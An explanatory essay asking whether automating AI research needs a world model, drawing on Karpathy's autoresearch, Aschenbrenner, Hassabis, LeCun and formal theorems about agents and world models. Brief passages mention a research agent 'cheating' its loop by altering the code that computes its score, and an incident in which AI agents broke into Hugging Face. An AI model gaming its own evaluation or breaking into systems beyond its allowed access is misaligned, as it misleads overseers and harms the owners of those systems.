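# Does automating AI research require a world model?

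## What the question asks

An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and interprets experiments on AI systems. Most rely on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. For example, it gives "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is". The same training lets it write code. Critics say language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change, and lack a body through which to learn one. How much this matters for AI research depends on what the missing model is supposed to represent.

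### One experiment, from idea to decision

*autoresearch*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), is a small example of automated AI research. It provides a training setup on which an AI agent, a language model with tools for editing files and running programs, can experiment overnight. The agent edits one file, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), reads one score, keeps the change if the score improved, and starts again. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night. The human writes only the instructions. According to Fortune (2026), some critics saw little in it beyond AutoML, an automated search process that Google, Microsoft and other laboratories have used for years.

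Suppose the agent works on the learning-rate schedule. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The learning rate sets the size of those steps, and the schedule varies it over the run. In Karpathy's setup, the rate falls during the last part of training, called the warmdown. A warmdown ratio of 0.5 means the warmdown takes up half the run. In a trial that the chip maker Cerebras describes in *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), an agent raised this ratio in stages from 0.5 to 0.95.

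A stage of such a climb starts when the agent chooses an idea. It has the current code, a log of earlier runs and whatever it learned about training from text, and it must pick one change out of thousands. It might pick a ratio of 0.7 because it predicts that a longer decline in step size will let the parameters settle and so improve the score. It could also pick a change at random, without a prediction, and run it to see whether the score improves.

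Writing the code then means changing one number. A more ambitious idea, such as a new type of layer, might take a hundred lines, and the agent would have to predict whether the program will run at all. This is also a prediction, but about software, and running the program usually tests it within seconds.

The agent starts the training with a typed command and has nothing to do while it runs. Training has a physical side, since it heats the chips and uses electricity, but the agent doesn't touch the hardware.

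The evaluation code prints a score at the end of the run. If the score is slightly better than the previous best, the agent has to judge whether the gain is real, because the same code gives slightly different scores with different random seeds. The seed is the number that fixes the model's initial parameters and other chance elements of a run. Karpathy's rule for keeping or discarding a change is mechanical, but the agent has no such rule for choosing what to try next. With one more result in the log, it has to make that choice again, and could try a ratio of 0.8 or something unrelated to the schedule.

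| Step | In the example | Body | Code | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the idea | Lengthen the warmdown from 0.5 to 0.7 | No | No | Yes, unless the choice is random |
| Write the code | Change one number in the training file | No | Yes | Only of whether the program will run |
| Train | Five minutes on one GPU | No | Yes | No |
| Read the score | Compare it with the previous best | No | Yes | No, but some knowledge of how much scores vary by chance |
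| Decide what to try next | Go on to 0.8, or leave the schedule alone | No | No | Yes, unless the choice is random |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, computed the average cost per experiment in each of nine research setups. The median was roughly 127 dollars, for 42.3 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Laboratories therefore have limited computing power for experiments, and every bad idea an agent tries uses some of it up.

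### World models, physical and otherwise

The idea of a world model goes back at least to 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry models of the world in their minds and can use them to try out actions before taking them. In its simplest form, a modern world model predicts the next state from a current state and an action, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey still awaiting peer review. A program that can work out the position on a chessboard after a given move has, in this sense, a world model of chess, even if it has no information about physical properties such as the weight of the pieces.

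Not everyone uses the term this way. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition, and noted that the term is also applied to video generators that cannot predict the effect of an action. It proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast what follows from an action, from generative simulators, which produce realistic sensory data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the term more narrowly. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, and treats "world model" and "physical world model" as synonyms. Someone who adopts that definition and says that language models have no world model is making a claim about objects and forces. Under the definition in Chu and colleagues' survey, the same claim would be much bolder, because it would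 also cover chess, software and experiments.

A physical world model is a world model of objects, space and forces, usually learned from video, sensors or robots. A working one would predict that a cup slides off a tray when somebody tilts the tray. A research world model predicts the result of an AI experiment before anyone runs it. In *AI4AI needs its own "world model"*, the physicist and AI researcher Ziming Liu illustrates the physical kind by asking how a ball's path would change if gravity doubled, and the research kind by asking how the training curve would change if he doubled the learning rate.

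Chu and colleagues' classification suggests why experiments are hard to predict even when they run on a computer. They distinguish physical, digital, social and scientific worlds by the kind of law that governs each. In the digital world, which includes web pages and file systems, people wrote the rules and can look them up. In the scientific world, the mechanisms are only partly known, and predictions must be checked against measurements. A training run belongs to both, because its code is fully specified but nobody can tell from the code how well the finished model will predict text.

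Wang and colleagues give the research world model a formal definition. An environment E consists of the starting recipe: the model, the data, the compute budget and the way of scoring. An intervention a is a specified change to that recipe. Running it produces a trained model with a new score. The gain g is the starting score minus the new score where lower scores are better, and the new score minus the starting score where higher scores are better, so that a positive number is always an improvement. H is the history of earlier experiments. The research world model M then supplies a predicted gain,

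ĝ = M(E, a, H),

and M aims at the median gain, since repeated runs of the same change do not all score alike. In the example, E is Karpathy's five-minute setup with its current code, a is the move from 0.5 to 0.7, H is the log, and ĝ might be an improvement of 0.002. E has to be in the formula because a new schedule that helps one model on one budget can harm another. Liu asks for more than a final number. He wants a mapping from the configuration of a model to the whole course of its training.

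The human counterpart of a world model is experimental intuition, a researcher's ability to judge whether an experiment will work before running it. Liu calls it "Vibe Training" and says it comes from seeing many results and finding patterns in them. He recalls a friend in computer vision who had seen a certain trick improve performance every time. Liu suspected the trick would hurt performance in language processing, and it did when the friend tried it. Both had experimental intuition, but the friend's came from a single subfield.

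### Grounding and embodiment

Grounding connects a system's symbols to something outside them, such as a sensor reading or a program's output. If an agent writes "a ratio of 0.7 is better" after a run with that ratio returned a better score, the sentence is grounded in the run's result. If the agent had copied the sentence from a forum post, it would not be grounded in the agent's own setup. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in a physical environment. A robot arm that senses a cup slipping is embodied, and many researchers also count a simulated body, such as a car in a physics simulator.

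Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a body provides grounding but that an agent can be grounded without one. They imagine an agent on a server that browses the internet, edits files, runs code and learns from the results. Karpathy's agent, with its five-minute runs, is a modest version of this. Having a body also does not guarantee having a world model. Ma and Narayanan cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models are optional.

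### Three claims

People who say that AI research does not need a world model may be making any of three claims:

- **No body.** An automated researcher can do AI research without sensing or acting in a physical environment.
- **No physics.** It can do so without a model of objects, space and forces.
- **No forecast.** It can do so without a predictive model of any kind, including one of its own experiments.

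The no-body claim can be true while the no-physics claim is false, since a system with no body might still need physical knowledge and could learn it from video. The no-forecast claim implies the no-physics claim, because a physical world model is one kind of predictive model, but the reverse does not hold. An agent that doesn't know how a ball falls may still need to know how doubling the learning rate changes the training curve. So the no-body and no-physics claims can both be true while the no-forecast claim is false, and an argument that AI research happens entirely in code is relevant only to those first two claims. Liu rejects the no-forecast claim but does not call for a robot.

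"Need" is also ambiguous. An agent with unlimited experiment compute could run every change it can write down and keep the best, without forecasting anything. With only thirty runs, it has to choose which changes to try, and the question becomes how much worse it does without a forecast. Even if the agent needs forecasts, it may not need a separate component that anyone would call a world model. A language model that has read thousands of papers on training may already make useful predictions while picking an idea. Wang and colleagues allow for this, since in their account the inference may stay implicit in the model's computation or appear as written reasoning.

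### The measures

Validation loss measures how well a language model predicts text kept out of its training. The model assigns a probability to each token (often a word or part of one) based on the text before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. In bits, the loss is 1 for a token given a probability of one half and 4 for a token given a probability of one sixteenth.

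The trouble with an average per token is that models cut text into tokens of different lengths, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Bits per byte removes the difference. The calculation in Karpathy's code, as *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* sets it out, adds up the surprise over all the tokens, adds up their lengths in bytes (a byte stores one plain English letter), divides, and converts the result to bits:

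bits per byte = Σ(−ln p) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If the next token is "rate", which has four bytes, and the model gave it a probability of one sixteenth, the loss is 4 bits over 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. Differences between experiments are often in the third decimal place, where chance can affect the result. Wang and colleagues retrained five small reference models with three seeds each and found standard deviations between 0.0034 and 0.0057 bits per byte in the average over ten tasks. In those setups, a gain of 0.002 from a single run would be weak evidence of an improvement.

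Spearman's rank correlation scores a forecaster by comparing the predicted order of a set of experiments with the measured order. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (exactly right). With n experiments and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank. If a forecaster ranks four changes A, B, C, D and the true order is B, A, C, D, then A and B are each one place off and the score is 0.8. This measure suits an agent that only needs to know which experiments to run first. It doesn't depend on the size of the gains, so a forecaster who predicts every gain ten times too large can still score 1.

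R², as used here, is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. It ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation that predictions and results have in common. A correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of 0.49, which means about half the variation in the results goes along with variation in the predictions. R² depends on the spacing between results as well as their order, but it doesn't change if a forecaster is too optimistic by the same amount every time. Some researchers use the symbol for a stricter measure that is lowered by such an error and can fall below zero.

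All these scores mean little unless the forecaster was tested on cases it did not learn from. In experiments on one small model, Wang and colleagues supplied 320 results and asked for predictions of 160 others, which they withheld. When the supplied results came from other setups, they also removed near-copies of the changes under test, so that a forecaster could not simply look up the result of a nearly identical change. With published experiments, a language model may also have seen the result in its training text, so it may answer correctly from memory.

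## The argument from digital work and the replies to it

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he replied to people who doubted that AI would soon transform the world, because robotics is hard and biology needs laboratories. AI doesn't have to master those fields first, he argued. It only has to automate AI research, and the better systems that come out of that research can then work on robots and biology. In steps, his argument runs as follows:

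1. AI researchers and engineers at leading laboratories can do their jobs "fully virtually".
2. The job consists of reading the literature, coming up with questions or ideas, writing code for experiments that test them, interpreting the results, and starting again.
3. A computer can measure the results of those experiments.
4. If AI keeps improving at its recent rate, it will do all of this as well as the best people. (Aschenbrenner expected that by the end of 2027.)
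5. So AI can automate AI research without robotics or laboratory work.

Aschenbrenner does not state premise 3 separately, but his argument depends on it, because an automated researcher that could not measure its results would have to ask a person which of its ideas had worked. In January 2026, Richard Socher, who heads the search company You.com, summarized the whole argument as "AI is code, and AI can code", as quoted in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*.

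To argue that the job is within reach, Aschenbrenner points out how little code some breakthroughs took. A residual connection, for example, just changes a layer's output from f(x) to f(x) + x, so the layer only has to learn a correction to its input. But the example is weaker evidence about finding ideas than about writing them down, because somebody had to pick this edit from thousands of others of the same length.

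### What Aschenbrenner says about intuition

Aschenbrenner imagines as many as 100 million automated researchers, but recognises that they would have no more chips for experiments than the people they replaced. He calls this limit on compute probably the most important obstacle to his forecast. He answers that the automated researchers would get at least ten times as much progress from each chip, partly by avoiding bugs and partly through better intuition about which experiments to run. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that a project could usually cut its compute by a factor of three to ten by avoiding bugs, getting things right the first time and running only the most informative experiments.

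An intern at a leading laboratory told Aschenbrenner that for months they had suggested experiments to their supervisor, a senior researcher, who kept replying that there was no need to run them because the results were predictable. Aschenbrenner attributes this intuition to years of trying things out on models. He also cites Jason Wei, another AI researcher, on "yolo runs", in which someone sets dozens of details of an experiment by intuition and gets them right on the first try. Wei thinks that people who can do this are 10 to 100 times better as researchers.

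The story is good evidence that senior researchers decide by forecasting, but not that they forecast well. If the supervisor turned an experiment down, nobody ran it, so nobody found out whether the prediction was right.

Aschenbrenner expects AI to acquire the same intuition and then exceed it. Automated researchers will have read the whole literature, can learn from every experiment their copies run, and could be "trained to predict the outcome of millions of ML experiments". He suggests that one of their first projects might be to develop a science of predicting a large run's success from its first 1% or from a smaller version of it.

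This is effectively a research world model, though Aschenbrenner doesn't call it one. The intern's supervisor predicted the gain, ĝ, from each proposed change, and Aschenbrenner wants a machine to do the same. He argues that AI research needs no robots, but he also thinks that forecasting experiments will be a large part of doing it well.

Training data from a million experiments would cost 127 million dollars, at the median of 127 dollars per experiment that Wang and colleagues computed. A large laboratory could pay that, and it already has records of its own past runs. Five-minute runs like Karpathy's cost far less, but a forecaster trained only on short runs may be wrong about long ones.

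### Is research that tidy?

Some critics object that Premise 2 makes research sound neater than it is, because describing the job as writing code and reasoning about results leaves out much of the detail of real workplaces. A researcher may lose a day to a graphics driver that won't install, and another to a training program that has stopped because two of its processes are each waiting for the other. Halfway through a run, a rounding problem may turn the loss into "not a number". On this view, automating AI research should be about as hard as automating remote office work in general.

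One reply is to accept most of this argument but argue that AI companies will try to automate AI research first, even though it may not be much easier to automate than other remote work. They have more data and expertise for it than for any other job, and AI researchers are very expensive to employ. Research also allows for trial and error, since a crashed run wastes some compute, whereas a wrong payment to a supplier can be hard to get back.

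This is a good objection to premise 4 and the date attached to it. It is a weaker objection to the conclusion about bodies, because broken drivers and stalled processes are also problems inside a computer, and an agent can read the error message and try something else.

### Checkable fields and natural science

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has challenged premise 3 more specifically. In January 2026 he shared a session at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to Digital Watch's record of the session, *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei stood by his prediction that AI could match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. His reason was a loop in which AI helps build better AI by writing code and doing research.

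Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics are easier to automate, partly because people can verify the output. In the natural sciences, he said in the transcript that A Letter a Day published, you may not know whether a chemical compound or a physics prediction is right until you test it by experiment, which takes longer. He added that coming up with a good question or hypothesis is much harder than solving an existing problem, and that AI might need "one or two missing ingredients" to do it. He left open how the self-improvement loop would turn out.

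AI research falls on both sides of his line. Whether a new layer runs without crashing is a coding question that can be checked on a computer in seconds, but finding out whether the layer makes the model better requires an experiment, which can take days. AI experiments are more convenient than chemistry experiments because an agent can start one with a typed command and repeat it exactly, though it still has to wait and pay for the result.

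Hassabis compared the real world with chess, which DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned by playing against itself, and told Axios that the real world is "way messier" than a game. AlphaZero could use the rules of chess to work out the position after any move, but an agent considering a new learning-rate schedule has no such rules for working out the resulting score.

Even a finished experiment may not show whether the research was valuable. Liu observes that research agents can already produce papers of average quality with little human help, but people struggle to judge what those papers are worth and to use their ideas in real systems. Bits per byte can rank two training recipes, but no comparable metric exists for whether a paper's question was worth asking. Premise 3 therefore holds for Karpathy's kind of research and only partly for other research.

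Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that he was sure large foundation models would be a key component of the final system, and wondered only whether they would be the sole component. In January he put human-level AI five to ten years away, but by October he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

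### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong starting point. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds physical world models for uses such as robotics and industrial control. He therefore has a financial stake in the view, though he had already worked on the idea for more than 15 years.

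Much of LeCun's case is about action. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes him as saying that he cannot imagine agents that are unable to predict the consequences of their actions. People plan by imagining what would follow from each option. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun told Gamble, an investor in his company, that reasoning is a search through a world model, which language models lack. They produce one token after another, and he regards their written reasoning as a very inefficient workaround.

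LeCun also argues from the kind of data that language models learn from. "Language is easy", he said at Davos. A language model chooses its next token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so it can give every option a probability. Nobody can do that for video. The number of possible black-and-white frames of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has over 2.4 million digits. Most of the detail in video is also unpredictable. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, he says, you know that it will fall but not in which direction. He spent ten years trying to predict video pixel by pixel and calls that period essentially a failure.

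AMI Labs uses a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) to avoid this problem. JEPA converts its input into a compact description that leaves out unpredictable details, and it makes its predictions in terms of that description. In the pen example, the description might include that the pen is falling but not the angle.

Finally, LeCun thinks text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together carry roughly two million bytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, which he puts at the same order of magnitude as all the text used to train a large language model.

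LeCun makes an exception for code. He told Gamble that language models work well in coding and mathematics because manipulating symbols is "the substrate of reasoning" in those domains. At the RAISE Summit, he said that language models write code but are "completely useless" on real signals such as video or industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

LeCun rules out language models more firmly on some occasions than on others. In June 2026 he called building better ones "kind of a slow way" forward, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). His wording suggests that this approach might eventually work. In September he told an audience in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026)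 reported.

LeCun says less about AI that improves itself. His interview with Forlini (2026), published on 1 October as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, is mainly about risk. In it he blames leaky test environments for recent incidents, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and says the agents did exactly what people had asked. His remarks in Seoul on 12 October, reported by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, are more relevant. He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated. He also said that no superhuman system will appear suddenly, because AI evolves gradually and in many areas at once. This prediction about speed does not rule out language models doing a good deal of AI research in the meantime.

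### Does his criterion apply to a training run?

LeCun's exception for software covers manipulating symbols, and a training run involves more than that. The code is discrete, but running it moves millions or billions of parameters through a continuous space, and chance affects the path they take. The exception therefore doesn't clearly settle the matter in Aschenbrenner's favour, even though AI research consists largely of software.

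The smallest possible example has one parameter, w, and a loss of ½hw², where h measures how steeply the loss curves. The best value of w is zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves w against the slope of the loss by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

w(new) = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

So each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. With h = 1 and a learning rate η of 1.9, the multiplier is −0.9 and training converges, with w shrinking to about half a percent of its starting size after 50 steps. Changing two digits in the program to make the learning rate 2.1 gives a multiplier of −1.1, and training diverges, with w growing about 117-fold after 50 steps.

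Anyone who knows h can calculate the limit here, η = 2/h. A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and the curvature changes during training, so a programmer cannot determine the limit from the code. In this respect, a training run is more like LeCun's pen than a program that sorts a list.

| | Source code | Training run | Pen falling on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Characters from a fixed set | Millions or billions of continuous parameters | The shade of every pixel |
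| Role of chance | None | The random seed shifts the score slightly | Tiny movements decide the direction |
| What a planner wants to know | Whether the program will run | Roughly what the final score will be | That the pen will fall |
| How to check | Run it, often in seconds | Train for minutes, days or weeks | Let go |

But the similarity also gives a language model a way to avoid the problem. LeCun's remedy for video is to ignore unpredictable detail and predict an abstract summary, and an AI experiment already produces such a summary in its score. Someone choosing a learning rate needs to forecast only that score, not the final value of each parameter. The forecaster also learns from unusually simple data, because a training recipe and its result fit on a page of code and figures. LeCun's complaint that text leaves out most of what a child sees matters much less when the thing to predict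 is a logged score.

His demand that agents predict the consequences of their actions is harder to avoid, and he makes no exception for software. For an automated researcher, the action is a change to a training recipe and the consequence is the score. His definition of intelligence supports the same requirement. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) describes a post in which he says that real intelligence appears when you solve new problems without prior training. Research problems are new in this sense, because nobody has solved them yet. If he is right about agents in general, then an automated researcher needs a world model, but a research world model would be enough, because his reasons for using video and sensors don't apply to learning rates.

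### Can a program's output provide grounding?

Many critics who say AI needs a body do so because they think words get their meaning from contact with the world. Ma and Narayanan distinguish having a body from having contact with the world. They define intelligence as having motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and the ability to learn from experience, and then ask what each of these requires.

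- Motivation requires grounding, because an agent must be able to tell better states from worse ones, and patterns among symbols don't supply that order.
- Prediction does not. Language models predict text very well from its statistics alone.
- Understanding causes requires an environment with consistent rules, in which the agent can act and see what changes.
- Learning from experience requires both a way to value outcomes and a way to move towards better ones. Programs have done this in chess and Go without a body.

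None of the four requires a body, so Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence does not require one either.

The difference between predicting and understanding causes matters for AI research. Suppose that every large model in the published literature uses the same learning-rate schedule. A system that has only read about these models can predict that the next large model will do well with that schedule, but it can't tell whether the schedule helped or whether the models did well only because of their size. A training run that changes only the schedule can distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues therefore build their definition around an intervention.

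Ma and Narayanan require grounding to be consistent and causal. The score from a training run meets that standard fairly well. It varies only slightly with the random seed, and it depends on what happened in training rather than on what the agent wrote in its notes. The agent also has more direct access to the things it works with than a household robot does. "Learning rate" refers to a variable in a program, which the agent can change directly, though an agent on a server never touches what "cup" refers to.

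The score grounds an agent's claims only if the agent cannot alter the code that computes it, because otherwise the number no longer depends on the quality of the model. It also grounds only claims about what it measures. After a successful run, an agent can justifiably write that the new schedule lowered bits per byte on this text, but not that the schedule makes models reason better.

Ma and Narayanan still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, and that other definitions would lead to other conclusions. The difficulty of building an environment matters little for AI research, since the programming tools and computers that people use for it already exist. A larger gap in their argument is that their imaginary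 agent has abundant computing power and energy, so it can learn about causes through endless trial and error. A laboratory with a limited number of chips could not do this.

Their four properties include predictive ability, and they write that an agent must build an internal representation of its world to understand causes. They don't say that an agent can manage without a world model. Their paper supports doing AI research without a body, but not without forecasts.

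### Liu's missing language

Liu agrees that AI research needs no body, but denies that language is enough for it. Some people who work on using AI to improve AI believe that a language model with some extra training is enough. Liu thinks that language can eventually express everything, including researchers' taste, but that people have not yet had time to put everything in this field into words.

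Liu compares AI research with physics, which has had four centuries since Newton, by his count, and over two thousand years since Aristotle to build up its concepts and equations. AI research has had three years since ChatGPT. If gravity doubled, a student could use ½gt² to calculate that a ball dropped from rest would fall 9.8 metres in its first second instead of 4.9. Doubling the learning rate of a real network is as simple to describe, but no general formula gives the new training curve. Liu says he would happily agree that language is enough in perhaps two hundred years, when AI has a mature language.

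Until then Liu wants automated researchers to learn directly from experiments, as people do, but from far more of them. A productive researcher runs three to five rounds of experiments a day. Five a day for 250 working days is 1,250 a year, which Karpathy's agent would match in about two weeks of running overnight. With expensive models, a person may get only one run. So Liu proposes generating huge numbers of toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data, and using their results as training material. In his current version, an agent picks a toy model at random, experiments on it and looks for interesting behaviour, and Liu interprets what it finds. He warns that such data may be unrealistic, a problem roboticists know from simulators.

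Liu's comparison with physics is persuasive about theory, but it doesn't fully apply to language models. He uses "language" to mean a mature body of concepts and laws, while AI developers use it to mean the text a model trains on. That text includes code, tables of results and discussions of failed runs, and a model might learn patterns from them that no scientist has yet named. Experienced researchers can already forecast experiments without a finished theory. AI research also has some laws already. Aschenbrenner says that most AI researchers test an idea on small models and use scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and data, to estimate what will happen with large ones.

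Researchers can test whether a language model has learned enough from text to forecast experiments or has to train on results, as Liu proposes, but his essay contains no such test. Aschenbrenner is far more optimistic but recommends much the same training. He thinks AI could "easily" acquire the intuition, while Liu expects the process to be tedious.

### Body, physics and forecast

The argument from digital work shows that an automated researcher does not need a body to study models that exist only on computers. LeCun's objections do not undermine this conclusion, because the skills he says language models lack are either physical or predictive, and an agent can get the grounding it needs from a program's output. The argument also gives good support to the claim that the researcher does not need to understand physics when the experiments are on language models, since neither the steps of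 the job nor the score involves physical objects or forces. That support is weaker for research on robots or video models. A person designing a training recipe for a robot hand would use some knowledge of how things slip and fall, and an automated researcher probably would too.

The argument from digital work does not show that automated AI research can do without forecasts. An agent that can run any experiment by typing a command still has to choose which one to run, and Aschenbrenner himself relies on good forecasts to get more out of a limited supply of chips.

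## Theory of when an agent needs a predictive model

Choosing a good experiment seems to require some idea of how each candidate would turn out. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove the more general claim that any agent that does well enough in its environment must have a model of that environment. Their results depend on how well the agent has to do and on which tasks, and on what they count as a model.

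### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these results is a theorem from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, such as a thermostat. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem also applied to the brain, which they said must form models of its environment to regulate its own survival successfully and efficiently.

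Take a heating system. Let S be the weather, R the heater's setting, and Z the room temperature, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is high when the temperature varies a lot and zero when it is always the same. The proof then has three steps:

1. Suppose that in the same weather the regulator sometimes produces 19 degrees and sometimes 21. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. So the best regulator produces only one temperature for each kind of weather.
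2. Two settings might produce that same temperature. Switching between them at random achieves nothing, so the simplest of the best regulators always uses the same one.
3. The setting is therefore a function of the weather, R = f(S).

Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls their title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Under their definition, a regulator that merely copies its input to its output counts as a model, however complicated the system is. Their proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer it. The function could even be a constant, as Richens, Abel and colleagues note in *General agents contain world models* (2025), so a heater stuck on one setting could count as a model of the weather.

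Low entropy also means only that the outcome is predictable, so by this measure a heater that kept the room at 5 degrees all winter would be as successful as one that kept it at 20. But the main problem for an automated researcher is that f contains no predictions. It gives a setting for each kind of weather, and nobody could use it to find out what a different setting would have done.

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes these agents as a sign that the 1970 good regulator theorem doesn't generalise easily. It proves instead that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. This result is about how an observer can describe an agent, so it can't settle whether the agent needs forecasts to do its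 job.

Wentworth also repairs the theorem by adding conditions under which a regulator must build a model. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions. Its information arrives in two parts, and it must store what it needs from the first part until the second arrives, keeping as little as possible. The second part determines which of many tasks it faces, and these tasks must be varied enough that any difference in what it should believe about the system would change the right decision on at least one of them.

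Wentworth's proof roughly applies to an agent that has a log of a hundred training runs and room for a page of notes, and that may later be asked for a lower loss, a faster run or a smaller model. If the possible requests are varied enough, the shortest notes that still allow the best decision on all of them contain exactly the probabilities that the log supports. Real agents have limited memory and varied tasks, but the proof also assumes that they make the best possible decisions, which they don't.

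### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind drop the requirement of perfect decisions and use a stricter definition of a model. They define a world model as a set of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. They prove that anyone with access to a sufficiently capable agent's choices can approximate these probabilities.

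The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions to choose from. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent is a rule, or policy, that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

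The agent must be competent, which here means that its regret is bounded. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. It doesn't matter how the agent was built or trained.

Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose 30% of training runs at some high learning rate diverge, and an observer wants to find out whether the agent knows this. The observer sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways: take action A first and then have at most k of the next ten runs diverge, or take action B first and then have more than k diverge. The observer repeats this for each value of k and looks only at the first action.

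| k | Chance that at most k of 10 runs diverge | Chance that more than k diverge | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

A perfect agent switches from B to A at k = 3, and 3 divided by 10 is the divergence rate. With δ = 0.5 the agent may make the worse bet when the two chances are fairly close, so it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, and the observer's estimate would lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Writing p for the true probability and p̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

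|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten runs make a goal of depth 21, because the first action counts as one sub-goal and each run as two. For a perfect agent and p = 0.3, the error is at most about 0.14. The bound is the same for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with a hundred runs. So even a poor agent must have learned the probabilities well if it can pursue very long goals. Rare events are an exception. With p = 0.01, δ = 0.2 and a hundred runs, the bound is slightly larger than p, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

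The proof needs only about n such goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents that didn't meet the proof's assumptions. They trained these agents on records of random behaviour in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became capable of longer goals.

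Later work relaxes other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they see only in part, provided δ is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that low average regret over a set of tasks is enough, which is a more realistic assumption for real agents than a guarantee for every task.

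It is less clear how the agent uses its knowledge. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Cifuentes observes that when the environment is only partly visible, an agent can follow the best strategy for these goals by moving at random after its first action, so it only has to work out which of two bets has the better odds. That task is much narrower than planning a research project. But the agent's knowledge is clearly predictive, unlike the function in the 1970 theorem.

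### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues show that the result is different for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must reach with its next action, an observer can't narrow down any transition probability from its choices. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal state. It would choose the same action whether the chances for two actions were 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%.

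An agent that looks one step ahead doesn't need a world model in this sense, but it still needs to know which action is best. A research agent doesn't need to know how much each candidate change would help, as long as it ranks them correctly. Without a ranking, an agent with thousands of possible changes would have to pick at random, so this result gives little support to the view that research needs no forecasts at all.

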